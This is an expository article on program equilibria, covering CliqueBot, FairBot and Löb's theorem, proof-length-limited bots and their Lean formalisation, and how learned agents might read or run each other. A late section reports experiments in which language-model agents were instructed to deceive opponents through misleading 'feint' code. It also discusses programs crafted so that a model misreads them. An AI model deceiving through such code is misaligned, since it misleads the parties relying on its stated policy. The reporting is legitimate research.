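# Program equilibria and cooperation among agents that can only be observed through behaviour

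## Games between programs, and two ways of comparing programs

In a program game, each of two players submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses an action on its player's behalf. Game theorists study program games because self-interested players who would betray each other in an ordinary one-shot game can make cooperation stable by submitting the right programs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave such stable combinations of programs their name.

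All of this depends on agents being able to read each other's programs. A program of a dozen lines is easy to read, but a neural network is a long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and outsiders can often only send it inputs and look at the outputs. Researchers disagree about whether agents would still cooperate if they could compare each other only by what they do. Part of the difficulty is that "acts the same" is a much stranger relation between programs than "has the same text", even in the simplest game.

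### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives their payoffs, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, a player gets 3 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if the player itself defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) uses this rule for a whole family of such games. Tennenholtz illustrates the game with two programmers on a shared system, each deciding whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would rather have both disks open than neither, but likes it best when only the other programmer's disk is open.

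A player gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. A player who switches to cooperating when both defect goes from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defecting goes from 3 to 4.

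A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on it when the player responds as well as it can. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the player's best reply is to defect, which earns 3*p* + 1 on average. The opponent minimizes this by setting *p* to zero, so the minimax payoff is 1.

### Submitting a program instead of an action

The base game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the principals are the people or organisations that submit programs to play it. The notation *p*(*q*) means the action that program *p* outputs when it receives the text of program *q*. If the principals submit *p* and *q*, the actions are *p*(*q*) and *q*(*p*), and the base game's table gives the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, so neither principal gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays fixed.

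In the base game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting does not change the opponent's action. In the program game, a principal who switches from *p* to *p′* also changes the input to the opponent's program *q*, so the opponent's action may change from *q*(*p*) to *q*(*p′*). A program can therefore make its cooperation conditional on what the other principal submitted.

The programs have to finish, or there is no outcome to score. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a programming language without loops. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, require that every allowed program halts on every other. They also count the weights of a trained model, the bylaws of a company or the constitution of a state as a program, as long as the other side can inspect it.

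The idea of program equilibrium is older than the term. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces cooperation between programs that read each other from Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, through Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book on bounded rationality, to Tennenholtz. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Tennenholtz refers to John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

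Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the program game. If both principals submit the program "always defect", a principal who switches to any other program still faces a defector and gets at most 1. The program game can only add equilibria to those of the base game.

### CliqueBot and the folk theorem

The program that adds cooperation, which much of the literature calls CliqueBot, is one line long. It cooperates if the opponent's code equals its own and defects otherwise.

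When both principals submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each principal gets 3. If one principal submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The deviator then gets 1 if its program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither principal can get 4 by deviating, because that would require a program that defects while CliqueBot cooperates, and CliqueBot cooperates only with itself.

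To check whether an opponent's source code "equals mine", a program needs its own text, but it cannot store all of that text inside itself, since the copy would be as long as the program that contains it. Oesterheld mostly avoids this problem by giving every program its own source code along with the opponent's. Where the rules do not allow that, a programmer can write a quine, a program that rebuilds its full text from a stored template of part of it. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had to use a quine because programs in that setting do not receive their own text. According to Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Howard wrote out the self-recognising program in both English and a programming language.

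Tennenholtz then noticed that the two branches could contain actions other than "cooperate" and "defect". For any outcome of any base game, including outcomes in which players randomise, one can write a program that compares its own text with the text of every other player's program. If all the texts match, the program plays its own player's part in the chosen outcome. If one player's text differs, the program plays whatever holds that player to its minimax payoff. All players submit the same text, and the program uses a variable that records which player it acts for to select the part it plays.

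A deviator then gets at most its minimax payoff, so nobody gains by deviating provided the chosen outcome gave everyone at least that much. Payoffs with this property go by the name "individually rational". In the other direction, a principal in the Prisoner's Dilemma can always submit "always defect" and secure 1, so no program equilibrium pays anyone less. Put together, these give Tennenholtz's folk theorem: the payoffs that program equilibria can reach are exactly those that some strategies of the base game produce and that are individually rational for every player. (Game theorists use "folk theorem" for results of this shape because the original, about repeated games, circulated before anyone published it.)

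The theorem also permits outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Suppose the first player's program always cooperates and the second player's program cooperates half the time. The first player averages 1.5 and the second 3.5. The first player does poorly, but deviating would leave it with at most 1, so the arrangement is stable. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lists the large number of equilibria as one drawback of full transparency, because players have a hard time settling on one and, in some games, the new equilibria are much worse than the old ones.

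### What one comment does

Now suppose both principals choose CliqueBot, but one adds a comment, a line that the computer skips. The texts then differ by a few characters, so both programs defect and each principal gets 1.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "extremely fragile" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). For example, if somebody from another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions defect against each other. Oesterheld compared CliqueBot with four programs that reach cooperation by other means, some by searching for proofs about the opponent and one by running it. With suitable settings, those four cooperate in every pairing, but when any of them plays CliqueBot, both programs defect.

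The comment can leave the principal who added it worse off than mutual defection would, depending on how CliqueBot obtains its own text. If the rules give each program its text, the commented version tests for the commented text, and the result is 1 each, as above. But if CliqueBot is a quine, the comment falls outside the stored template, so the commented version still tests for the original text. It therefore cooperates with the original, which defects because it doesn't recognise the commented text. The principal who added the comment gets 0 and the other gets 4. Nakayama proves that for every self-recognising program there are others that cooperate with it while it defects, and calls these self-sacrificing. Any program that computes the same function but has a different text is an example.

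The two programs in this case differ only in their text, and they respond identically to any third program. They still fail to cooperate with each other, because each receives the other's text and those texts differ. So behaving alike is not enough for two programs to cooperate reliably. They must also respond to each other's behaviour and ignore the wording.

Nakayama offers a partial repair that uses a fixed list of instructions that have no effect. Two programs count as kin if they are identical once any listed instructions are stripped from the end of each. A program can check this in a finite number of steps, and Nakayama shows that there is a program that cooperates with exactly its kin. Adding listed instructions to the end of a program therefore doesn't prevent cooperation. But two kinship-recognising programs that still differ after stripping defect on each other, even if they implement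 the same idea or achieve the same effect with different instructions.

### Equality of behaviour

The more ambitious repair is to ignore the text and compare what the programs do. In a program game, a program's behaviour is its response to every possible opponent, not just its action in one match. This is an infinite list of programs, with "cooperate" or "defect" beside each. Two programs are equal in behaviour when their lists agree at every entry. Programs with the same text always have the same list, but so can programs with different texts, as the example of the harmless comment shows.

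Let B be a behavioural CliqueBot, which cooperates with a program X exactly when X and B act alike on every input.

B would have the properties we want from CliqueBot. If one principal submits B and the other submits a reworded B with the same behaviour, B cooperates because the behaviour matches. The reworded program also cooperates, because it responds to B as B responds to itself. Neither principal would gain by deviating, since a program that behaves differently from B meets defection and earns at most 1, while a program with B's behaviour cooperates with B and earns 3.

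Unfortunately there is no such program, at least none that always halts. To see this, suppose there were, and write the following program X:

1. If the opponent's text equals X's own text, defect.
2. Otherwise, run B on the opponent's text and output whatever B outputs.

X is easy to build. Its first line makes the same comparison as CliqueBot but takes the opposite action, and its second line always finishes because B does. X acts as B does on every input except possibly X itself. What does B do when it plays against X?

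Suppose B cooperates with X. X defects against X, so the two programs disagree on the input X. They do not act alike on every input, and B should have defected.

Suppose instead that B defects against X. Then B and X both defect on the input X, and by construction they agree on all other inputs. They therefore act alike on every input, so B should have cooperated with X.

Either way B breaks its specification, so B cannot exist. The table shows the circle in a world with only four programs. Each row lists one program's responses, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

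| | against "always defect" | against "always cooperate" | against B | against X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always defect" | D | D | D | D |
| "Always cooperate" | C | C | C | C |
| B | D | D | C | ? |
| X | D | D | C | D |

B must cooperate with exactly those programs whose row equals its own. Without X's row and column, which are the last ones in the table, B's entries all satisfy this rule. With X included, neither possible entry at the question mark does. If the entry is C, the last two rows differ, so it should be D. But if it is D, the rows are equal, so it should be C.

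The table also shows that the impossibility depends on X being admissible. A designer who controls the list of admissible programs can keep B by excluding X. But excluding X is hard in any ordinary programming language, because anyone who can read B can write X in two lines. Letting B toss coins does not remove the impossibility if B must still cooperate with its equals with probability 1 and defect against all other programs with probability 1.

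Nakayama derived the same negative result from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether they compute a given function. That approach is more general, but it relies on programs that may run forever. The argument from X works even if every program must halt, because X halts on every input if B does.

Philosophers discussed a simpler version of the circle before anyone wrote it as code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two players whose intentions are fully visible. If one's strategy is "do the same as the other" and the other's is "do the opposite", no pair of actions satisfies both. If both imitate, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and nothing determines which they choose. Nigel Howard, in a systematic study of such conditional strategies, avoided the problem by arranging the games in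 levels, so that a strategy at one level can respond only to strategies one level down. Cooperation then appears in equilibrium from the third level up. But, as the encyclopedia notes, somebody has to decide which level the players are at and who gets to imitate whom.

### What an agent may know about its opponent

B fails because it must be right about every opponent, on every input, by its own computation. Each of the main positions on cooperation between agents avoids the circularity by dropping part of this requirement. Which part it can drop depends on the access an agent has to its opponent.

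Duclaux and colleagues represent access as a map from each program to what the opponent learns about it. If the map has the same output for every program, the opponent learns nothing, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, and both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Agents have the fullest access to each other when they can read source code, as in the original program game. An agent that can read its opponent's code can look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and may defect if it finds none. It doesn't need to determine whether the two programs are equal. For trained networks, the weights take the place of source code. The formal setup is the same, but weights are much harder to read. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that at least one of the two networks would have to take as input a network with as many parameters as it has itself,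 whereas most successful models are far larger than their inputs.

An agent may instead be allowed to run a copy of its opponent on inputs it chooses. It can then check only the entry in the endless list that affects its payoff, which is the opponent's response to the agent itself. Query access is weaker because somebody else holds the model and returns its outputs, as with a commercial model behind an interface. The agent sees only as many entries as it has time or permission to request.

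Before they act, agents can receive a similarity score, a number that measures how alike their policies are. A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. The score might come from a mediator, and knowing that both policies came from the same code base can play a similar part. Neither agent has to compute the comparison, so the contradiction in B does not arise. An agent may instead have only a record of past play, from which it can estimate how the opponent responds and revise the estimate as the game goes on.

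Sceptics about behavioural comparison avoid the circularity by giving up cooperation. They worry about an opponent that matches on every input anyone thought to check but defects on the one that matters.

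## The view that agents must read each other's programs

The best reason to think that agents need each other's code is that a program can pass every test and still defect in the one match that decides the payoffs. Such a program is easy to write. Its programmer stores the text of one particular opponent inside it, then has it defect against that opponent and cooperate with all others. Testing it against a million other opponents would show only cooperation, but anyone who read the code would see the stored text and the line that defects. A proof about the program can cover every possible input, not only those that somebody tried.

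### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) turns this idea into a program called FairBot. FairBot reads the opponent's program text and cooperates if it finds a proof, in Peano Arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. Peano Arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can express facts about programs because one can encode any program or proof as a whole number.

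FairBot cooperates with "always cooperate" because there is a short proof that this program will cooperate. It defects against "always defect" because no such proof exists, as long as the axioms prove only true statements. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so Barasz and colleagues call FairBot unexploitable.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though most people who have been asked predicted at first that they would defect. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has a line of code for going first. The first therefore seems to need to prove that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on, until both give up and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, without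 hints, what the two would do. All of them, like Critch, got it wrong at first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, gave audiences totalling about a hundred computer science students and faculty five minutes to discuss the question, and around 95% predicted defection.

In fact the two FairBots cooperate.

### Löb's theorem

□P means "there is a proof of P", so □P → P means "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". If the axioms prove □P → P for some statement P, then they also prove P. This is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

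Sound axioms cannot, in general, prove □P → P, the statement that if P is provable then P is true, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. For example, let P be "2 + 2 = 5". If the axioms could prove "if there is a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", then by Löb's theorem they would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Sound axioms can prove □P → P only for particular statements, and mutual cooperation between FairBots is one of them because of how FairBots are programmed.

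Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two FairBots whose source code may differ. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. Both facts can be read straight off the code.
2. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there is a proof of A and also a proof of B.
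3. By step 1, A and B are then both true. Hence □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. Nothing so far needed more than the code and elementary facts about proofs, so Peano Arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
6. Both FairBots find what they are looking for, and both cooperate.

Most of the argument is in step 5, which Critch, Dennis and Russell explain in terms of the agents themselves. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then both agents cooperate", using much the same trick as a quine. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The axioms are strong enough to check that proof, so they also prove that Ψ has one. Together, Ψ and the fact that it has a proof imply that both agents cooperate, so the axioms prove that too. The agents find this proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both agents cooperate.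 This conditional is equivalent to Ψ, so the argument has proved Ψ. Therefore Ψ has a proof, and both agents cooperate.

The proof avoids an endless regress because it refers to itself once instead of going through the levels one at a time. The argument doesn't work equally well for mutual defection. FairBot needs a proof only to cooperate, so a proof of mutual defection would do nothing to bring it about.

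Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. Each principal gets 3, and the only higher payoff in the base game is 4, which requires defecting against a program that cooperates. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A principal can't earn 4 by submitting a program that defects once it has proved that FairBot will cooperate, because that program would have different code, and FairBot would search for a proof that this code cooperates and find none. Critch imagines the two programs on separate computers in separate rooms, printing their answers at the same moment. Even though no signal passes between the printers, no program can print "defect" while FairBot prints "cooperate".

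### A limit on the length of proofs

No computer can search infinitely many proofs, so FairBot as defined above cannot run. Critch limits the search to proofs of up to *k* characters. Critch, Dennis and Russell call the resulting program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

DupocBot defects against everyone, including "always cooperate" and its own copies, if *k* is too small for any useful proof, but two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. Critch shows this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The theorem applies to a statement p(*k*) that depends on a number *k*. If the axioms prove, for every *k*, that p(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, and f grows fast enough, then the axioms prove p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. In proof systems designed for easy checking,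 "fast enough" means faster than the logarithm of *k*.

The proof that two DupocBots cooperate grows only logarithmically with *k*, because its length depends on the number of digits in *k*. A single proof of some fixed length covers all large values of *k*. Applying it to a particular value adds a few lines that contain the number, and even a billion has only ten digits. The length allowed for the proof grows in proportion to *k*, so the proof fits once *k* is large enough.

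The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, and finding the proof may take far too long. Going through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell answer that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If the programmers put the right proof at the top of the list, both programs stop within a fraction of a second. But the programmers must then know roughly what kind of opponent to expect, and the search gets slower the more freedom opponents have in how they write their code. Whether two DupocBots could finish on an ordinary computer with a smarter search was still an open problem in 2022, though Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that they could.

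Critch proves that any two programs following a rule he calls G-fairness will cooperate if both their proof-search limits are large enough, even if the limits differ and the programs come from different programmers. A program following this rule cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and it allows longer proofs when the opponent's code is long.

The result also holds when programs act partly at random. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds one. If the search limits are large and *q* is at least one half, two copies of the program both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* is 0.95. This matters for learned agents, which often act at random to some degree.

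### The condition is behaviour and the evidence is code

FairBot's condition for cooperating concerns how the opponent responds to FairBot, not how the opponent's code is written. FairBot uses the code only to try to prove what that response will be. So the proof-based approach is closer to comparing behaviour than its reliance on source code suggests.

Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if Peano Arithmetic proves, for every opponent, that both respond to it in the same way. They define "modal agents" as programs whose actions depend only on which statements about the opponent's behaviour can be proved. These statements may concern how the opponent treats the agent itself or certain simpler programs. FairBot and the two constant programs are modal agents. The paper proves that a modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. CliqueBot can treat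 such opponents differently because it reacts to the wording of their programs.

This is consistent with the impossibility of a behavioural CliqueBot, because a modal agent doesn't try to recognise its equals, and the guarantee covers only opponents whose equivalence can be proved.

A limit on proof length weakens the guarantee further. Suppose two programs both cooperate with DupocBot, but one is simple and the other is so convoluted that the shortest proof that it cooperates has more than *k* characters. DupocBot cooperates with the simple program and defects against the convoluted one, which gets 0. Critch, Dennis and Russell present this as an advantage because it rewards opponents for being "legible", or easy to verify. It could well encourage programmers to write clear code. But DupocBot also defects against agents that cannot make themselves legible, however well they behave.

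Another example in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that two programs can act alike without being equally protected from exploitation. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two programs respond identically to every opponent. Suppose an opponent cooperates with the exact text of FairBot and defects against all other texts. Both programs cooperate with it, because it cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot gets 3 and JustBot gets 0. Programs that react to wording can exploit JustBot in this way, but modal agents cannot, because they cannot distinguish it from FairBot.

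FairBot cooperates with "always cooperate", even though defecting would earn it 4. Its designers see this as a weakness and fix it with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against "always defect". A program that cooperates with everyone fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

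The second proof needs slightly stronger axioms. FairBot defects against "always defect" because it finds no proof that "always defect" will cooperate. Showing that this search fails requires knowing that Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods about "always defect". Peano Arithmetic cannot establish this about itself, so PrudentBot adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an extra axiom.

Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent that looks only at how the opponent treats the agent itself, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with "always cooperate". Both opponents provably cooperate with the agent, so it cannot tell them apart. To do so, it must consider how each would act against a third program, which it can work out from their code without the match being played.

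### The machine-checked results

Critch, Dennis and Russell also define CUPOD, or CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot. It cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent defects against it. This rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's, but with a limit of ten characters CupodBot cooperates even with "always defect", because no proof fits in ten characters. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

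Unlike the suspicious program, which cooperates with its own copy, the trusting CupodBot defects against its copy when its limit is large. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both find it. Critch, Dennis and Russell conclude that institutions that cooperate unless they learn the other side will defect should change their policy before they open their books to each other. They should instead cooperate only once they know the other side will cooperate.

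They conjectured, but did not prove, that when DupocBot meets CupodBot with large limits, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved this for every limit, in a proof system they built for the purpose. Its axioms treat the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them throughout DupocBot gives CupodBot.

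The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. This cannot happen, because the system proves only true statements. So both searches fail, and DupocBot defects by default and gets 4, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0.

The table gives the outcomes for large limits, with the action of the program on the left first.

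| | "Always cooperate" | "Always defect" | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

When CupodBot plays DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot searches for a proof of this, but no proof is short enough for it to find. An agent can therefore read an opponent's entire source code without errors and still not learn what the opponent will do, even when the program is five lines long.

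Duclaux and colleagues checked all of this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The work runs to about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Language models from Anthropic wrote most of the code, and the researchers designed the definitions and statements. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's pairing with itself.

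The remaining nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that some other search fails. One of them pairs DupocBot with a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, whose text it stores. A human reader can see at a glance that this program will cooperate with DupocBot, but it does so only after searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and finding none. To cooperate, DupocBot would need a proof of at most *k* characters that a search through all proofs of at most *k* characters fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists, so both programs might cooperate, or DupocBot might defect against a program that cooperates with it.

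The formalisation also revealed a mistake. Critch, Dennis and Russell define a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they state that it cooperates with "always cooperate". Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every opponent when its proof-search limit is large. If the program found a proof of the conditional, it would defect. "I cooperate" would then be false, which would make the conditional true whatever the opponent did. Since a proof of the conditional would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that the program finds such a proof and defects. If specialists can misjudge their own short programs, informal reading is an unreliable basis for trust.

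DupocBot does well in competition. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, three of them from a 2013 tournament on the forum LessWrong in which entries could see each other's source code. Programs that scored above average became more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. In two of the pairings, it is unsettled whether DupocBot finds a proof, and the simulation assumed that it does not. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. These results cover only a small, hand-picked set of programs, and adding two that each single out one opponent lowered the share reaching full cooperation from 100% to 97.5%.

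### From short programs to trained networks

Learned agents might be able to do the same, since Critch, Dennis and Russell think the results may extend beyond agents that write formal proofs. On their account, an agent needs a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and a language that can describe such derivations and the resources they require. They expect any sufficiently general reasoner to have these abilities or to benefit from gaining them.

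The agent being read poses a harder problem than the agent doing the reading. A proof that a network cooperates has to work through the network's arithmetic, and the numbers in it come from training, which doesn't explain why they produce cooperation. The programs in the Lean project are only a few lines each, yet proving how they behave when paired took about 20,000 lines. Another 96,000 went into proving one general fact about how the proof system checks its own proofs, which later projects may be able to reuse. Duclaux and colleagues name the gap between such toy programs and large networks as a main obstacle to applying the theory. Until someone closes this gap, a DupocBot that meets a large network will find no proof and defect, and two networks that each require such a proof before cooperating will both defect and get 1 each.

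A network might read another network without proving anything about it, by taking its weights as input and learning to interpret them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this fails, and the first is size. In a plain network every input number has at least one weight of its own, so two networks that read each other would each have to be larger than the other. Language models avoid this problem because they use the same weights at every position of their input. But by the paper's figures they can take in only hundreds of thousands of tokens (small chunks of text), while a modern policy network can have billions of weights.

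The other reason is that many sets of weights give the same behaviour. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 100 units has about 10 to the power of 158 orderings. Two training runs that start from different random numbers can also produce networks that behave similarly but have entirely different weights. A network that compared weights directly would defect against a shuffled copy of itself, just as CliqueBot defects against a copy with a harmless comment added, but there are vastly more ways for the weights to differ. To avoid this, the network would have to learn to recognise reordered weights as equivalent, and Lin and colleagues know of no workable method for that.

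Few experiments have studied learned agents that are transparent to each other. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites one earlier study, Hutter (2020), in which such agents, trained by trial and error, did not settle on cooperation.

### Writing the policy as code

If networks are too hard to read, an agent could use a readable policy instead. Lin and colleagues have a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write each policy as an ordinary program. The two sides take turns, and on each turn the model receives the opponent's current program and writes one in response. The system runs the new program, collects error messages and scores, and turns them into written feedback, which the model uses to revise the program.

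They tested this on three games with three-by-three payoff tables and on a foraging task in which two agents on a grid must pick up each food item together. In the three table games, the programs quickly reached the best joint outcome. In the hardest of these, each player could lose 30 points from a mismatch and gain at most 11, but the pair still settled on the maximum total of 22. The programs did less well at foraging, where some runs came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average swung widely and fell in the later stages. The method returned the programs from the sixteenth step because they had scored highest.

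None of this tests whether agents cooperate when they could gain by defecting, because both agents in the table games get the same payoff and the foraging rewards are shared. Lin and colleagues defend the open exchange of policies by arguing that agents have no incentive to deceive each other in fully cooperative tasks. The language model reads the opponent's code while writing the policy, but the finished policy, unlike FairBot, doesn't read anything. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, such a policy just picks an action, so the opponent does best by defecting.

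Here the program's text determines what the agent does, at least for one match, because the program that the other side reads is the program that runs. But nothing guarantees that the other side understands it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how well language models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They determined the right answers by running the strategies. To keep the models from guessing based on names, they also prepared one version of the code without comments or revealing class names, and another with all names replaced by random strings.

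| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models did only slightly worse when the names were removed, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. They did worse on strategies that act at random. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones very likely read code better, but the question was easier than the one FairBot has to answer. An opponent that always cooperates doesn't read the other program, so the models never had to predict how a program would treat a reader that was trying to predict the same thing about it.

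Suppose a program cooperates whenever a language model, given the opponent's code, predicts that the opponent will cooperate, and suppose the model is wrong 16% of the time, whether the opponent cooperates or defects. In the base game, an opponent that cooperates then gets 3 with probability 0.84 and otherwise 0, which averages 2.52. An opponent that defects gets 1 with probability 0.84 and otherwise 4, which averages 1.48. Cooperating remains the better choice until the error rate reaches one third, so this game does not require the certainty of a proof.

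But the 16% is an average over programs that nobody wrote to fool a language model. A principal who intends to defect can search for a program that the model misreads, and if the model does so reliably, the deviation earns 4. An accuracy score provides very little evidence about programs designed to mislead, which FairBot's guarantee covers.

### When the reader can be misled

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models play. Two agents, both running Kimi-K2, each submitted a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's code and wrote new programs, repeating this ten times. One type of agent aimed only for a high score, another aimed for a high score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third was told to deceive where that helped, including through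 the way its code looked. Each experiment ran ten times.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, labelled the tactics in each program. Only the deceptive agents made much use of feints, meaning code that seemed mainly intended to mislead. The feints gained them little, as they did not outscore their opponents by much. The honest agents lost a modest amount to the other two types. In a model of which types would spread over time, the honest and deceptive types could each persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the plain score-maximisers took over in the coin game. The tactic labels depend on the judgement of a single model, which saw each agent's own description of its strategy, while the opponent did not.

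The most telling result for this question is that the programs inspected the opponent's source most in the first round of submissions and much less afterwards. The agents kept reacting to each other, and the judge found only 9.9% of the later programs unrelated to what the opponent had done before. But they reacted by rewriting their programs between rounds, after reading the opponent's previous program. That program determined only what the opponent did last time, since the opponent was free to submit a different one next. A program that inspects the opponent's current code while it runs avoids this problem, but the agents largely stopped writing such programs.

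Prose is even easier to read, but it constrains what an agent does even less. Each of these agents first described its strategy in ordinary language and then turned the description into Python, and only the Python decided the moves. Critch, Dennis and Russell give the example of two organisations that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. If each has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, the prediction makes itself true, by the same reasoning as with two DupocBots. But the statement doesn't enforce cooperation, which still depends on staff following their organisation's policies. Staff might interpret those policies differently when the time comes, whereas DupocBot's code determines its move.

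A neural network's weights, together with the rule for picking an output, determine how likely it is to give each response to any input, but hardly anyone can read them. Duclaux and colleagues expect help from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute, which might identify features of a model that other agents could reason about. A principal can also use a short, readable program that passes the opponent's code to a language model and plays whatever the model answers. Reading that program reveals almost nothing about what it will do, because the decision depends on the model's weights.

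Finally, someone has to make sure that the program an agent shows is the one that plays the game. The theory assumes that it is, and Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial parts of their set-up.

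## The view that running the opponent is enough

An agent that cannot read its opponent's code or weights may still be able to run the opponent. The agent runs a copy on the input the opponent will get in the real match, sees whether the copy cooperates, and then does the same. On this view, cooperation requires only the right to run the opponent.

Cooper and colleagues favour this approach partly because a program that only runs its opponents responds the same way to any two that act the same, so added comments and shuffled weights make no difference. Such a program can also handle a large neural network that nobody could prove anything about, since running a network doesn't require understanding how it works.

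Running the opponent exposes even a program that stores one agent's text and defects only against that agent. When that agent runs the program on the same text, it immediately sees the program defect.

### Why two copying programs never finish

The obvious program runs the opponent's program with its own text as the input and copies the output. Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that this works if one principal submits the program first and the other then chooses a reply. The second principal can only choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and prefers the payoff of 3 from cooperation to the payoff of 1 from defection.

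If both principals submit the program, however, neither copy ever gives an answer, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem by adding one line at the start:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's text and output whatever it outputs.

Here ε is a small number such as 0.01. The literature calls this program the ε-grounded FairBot.

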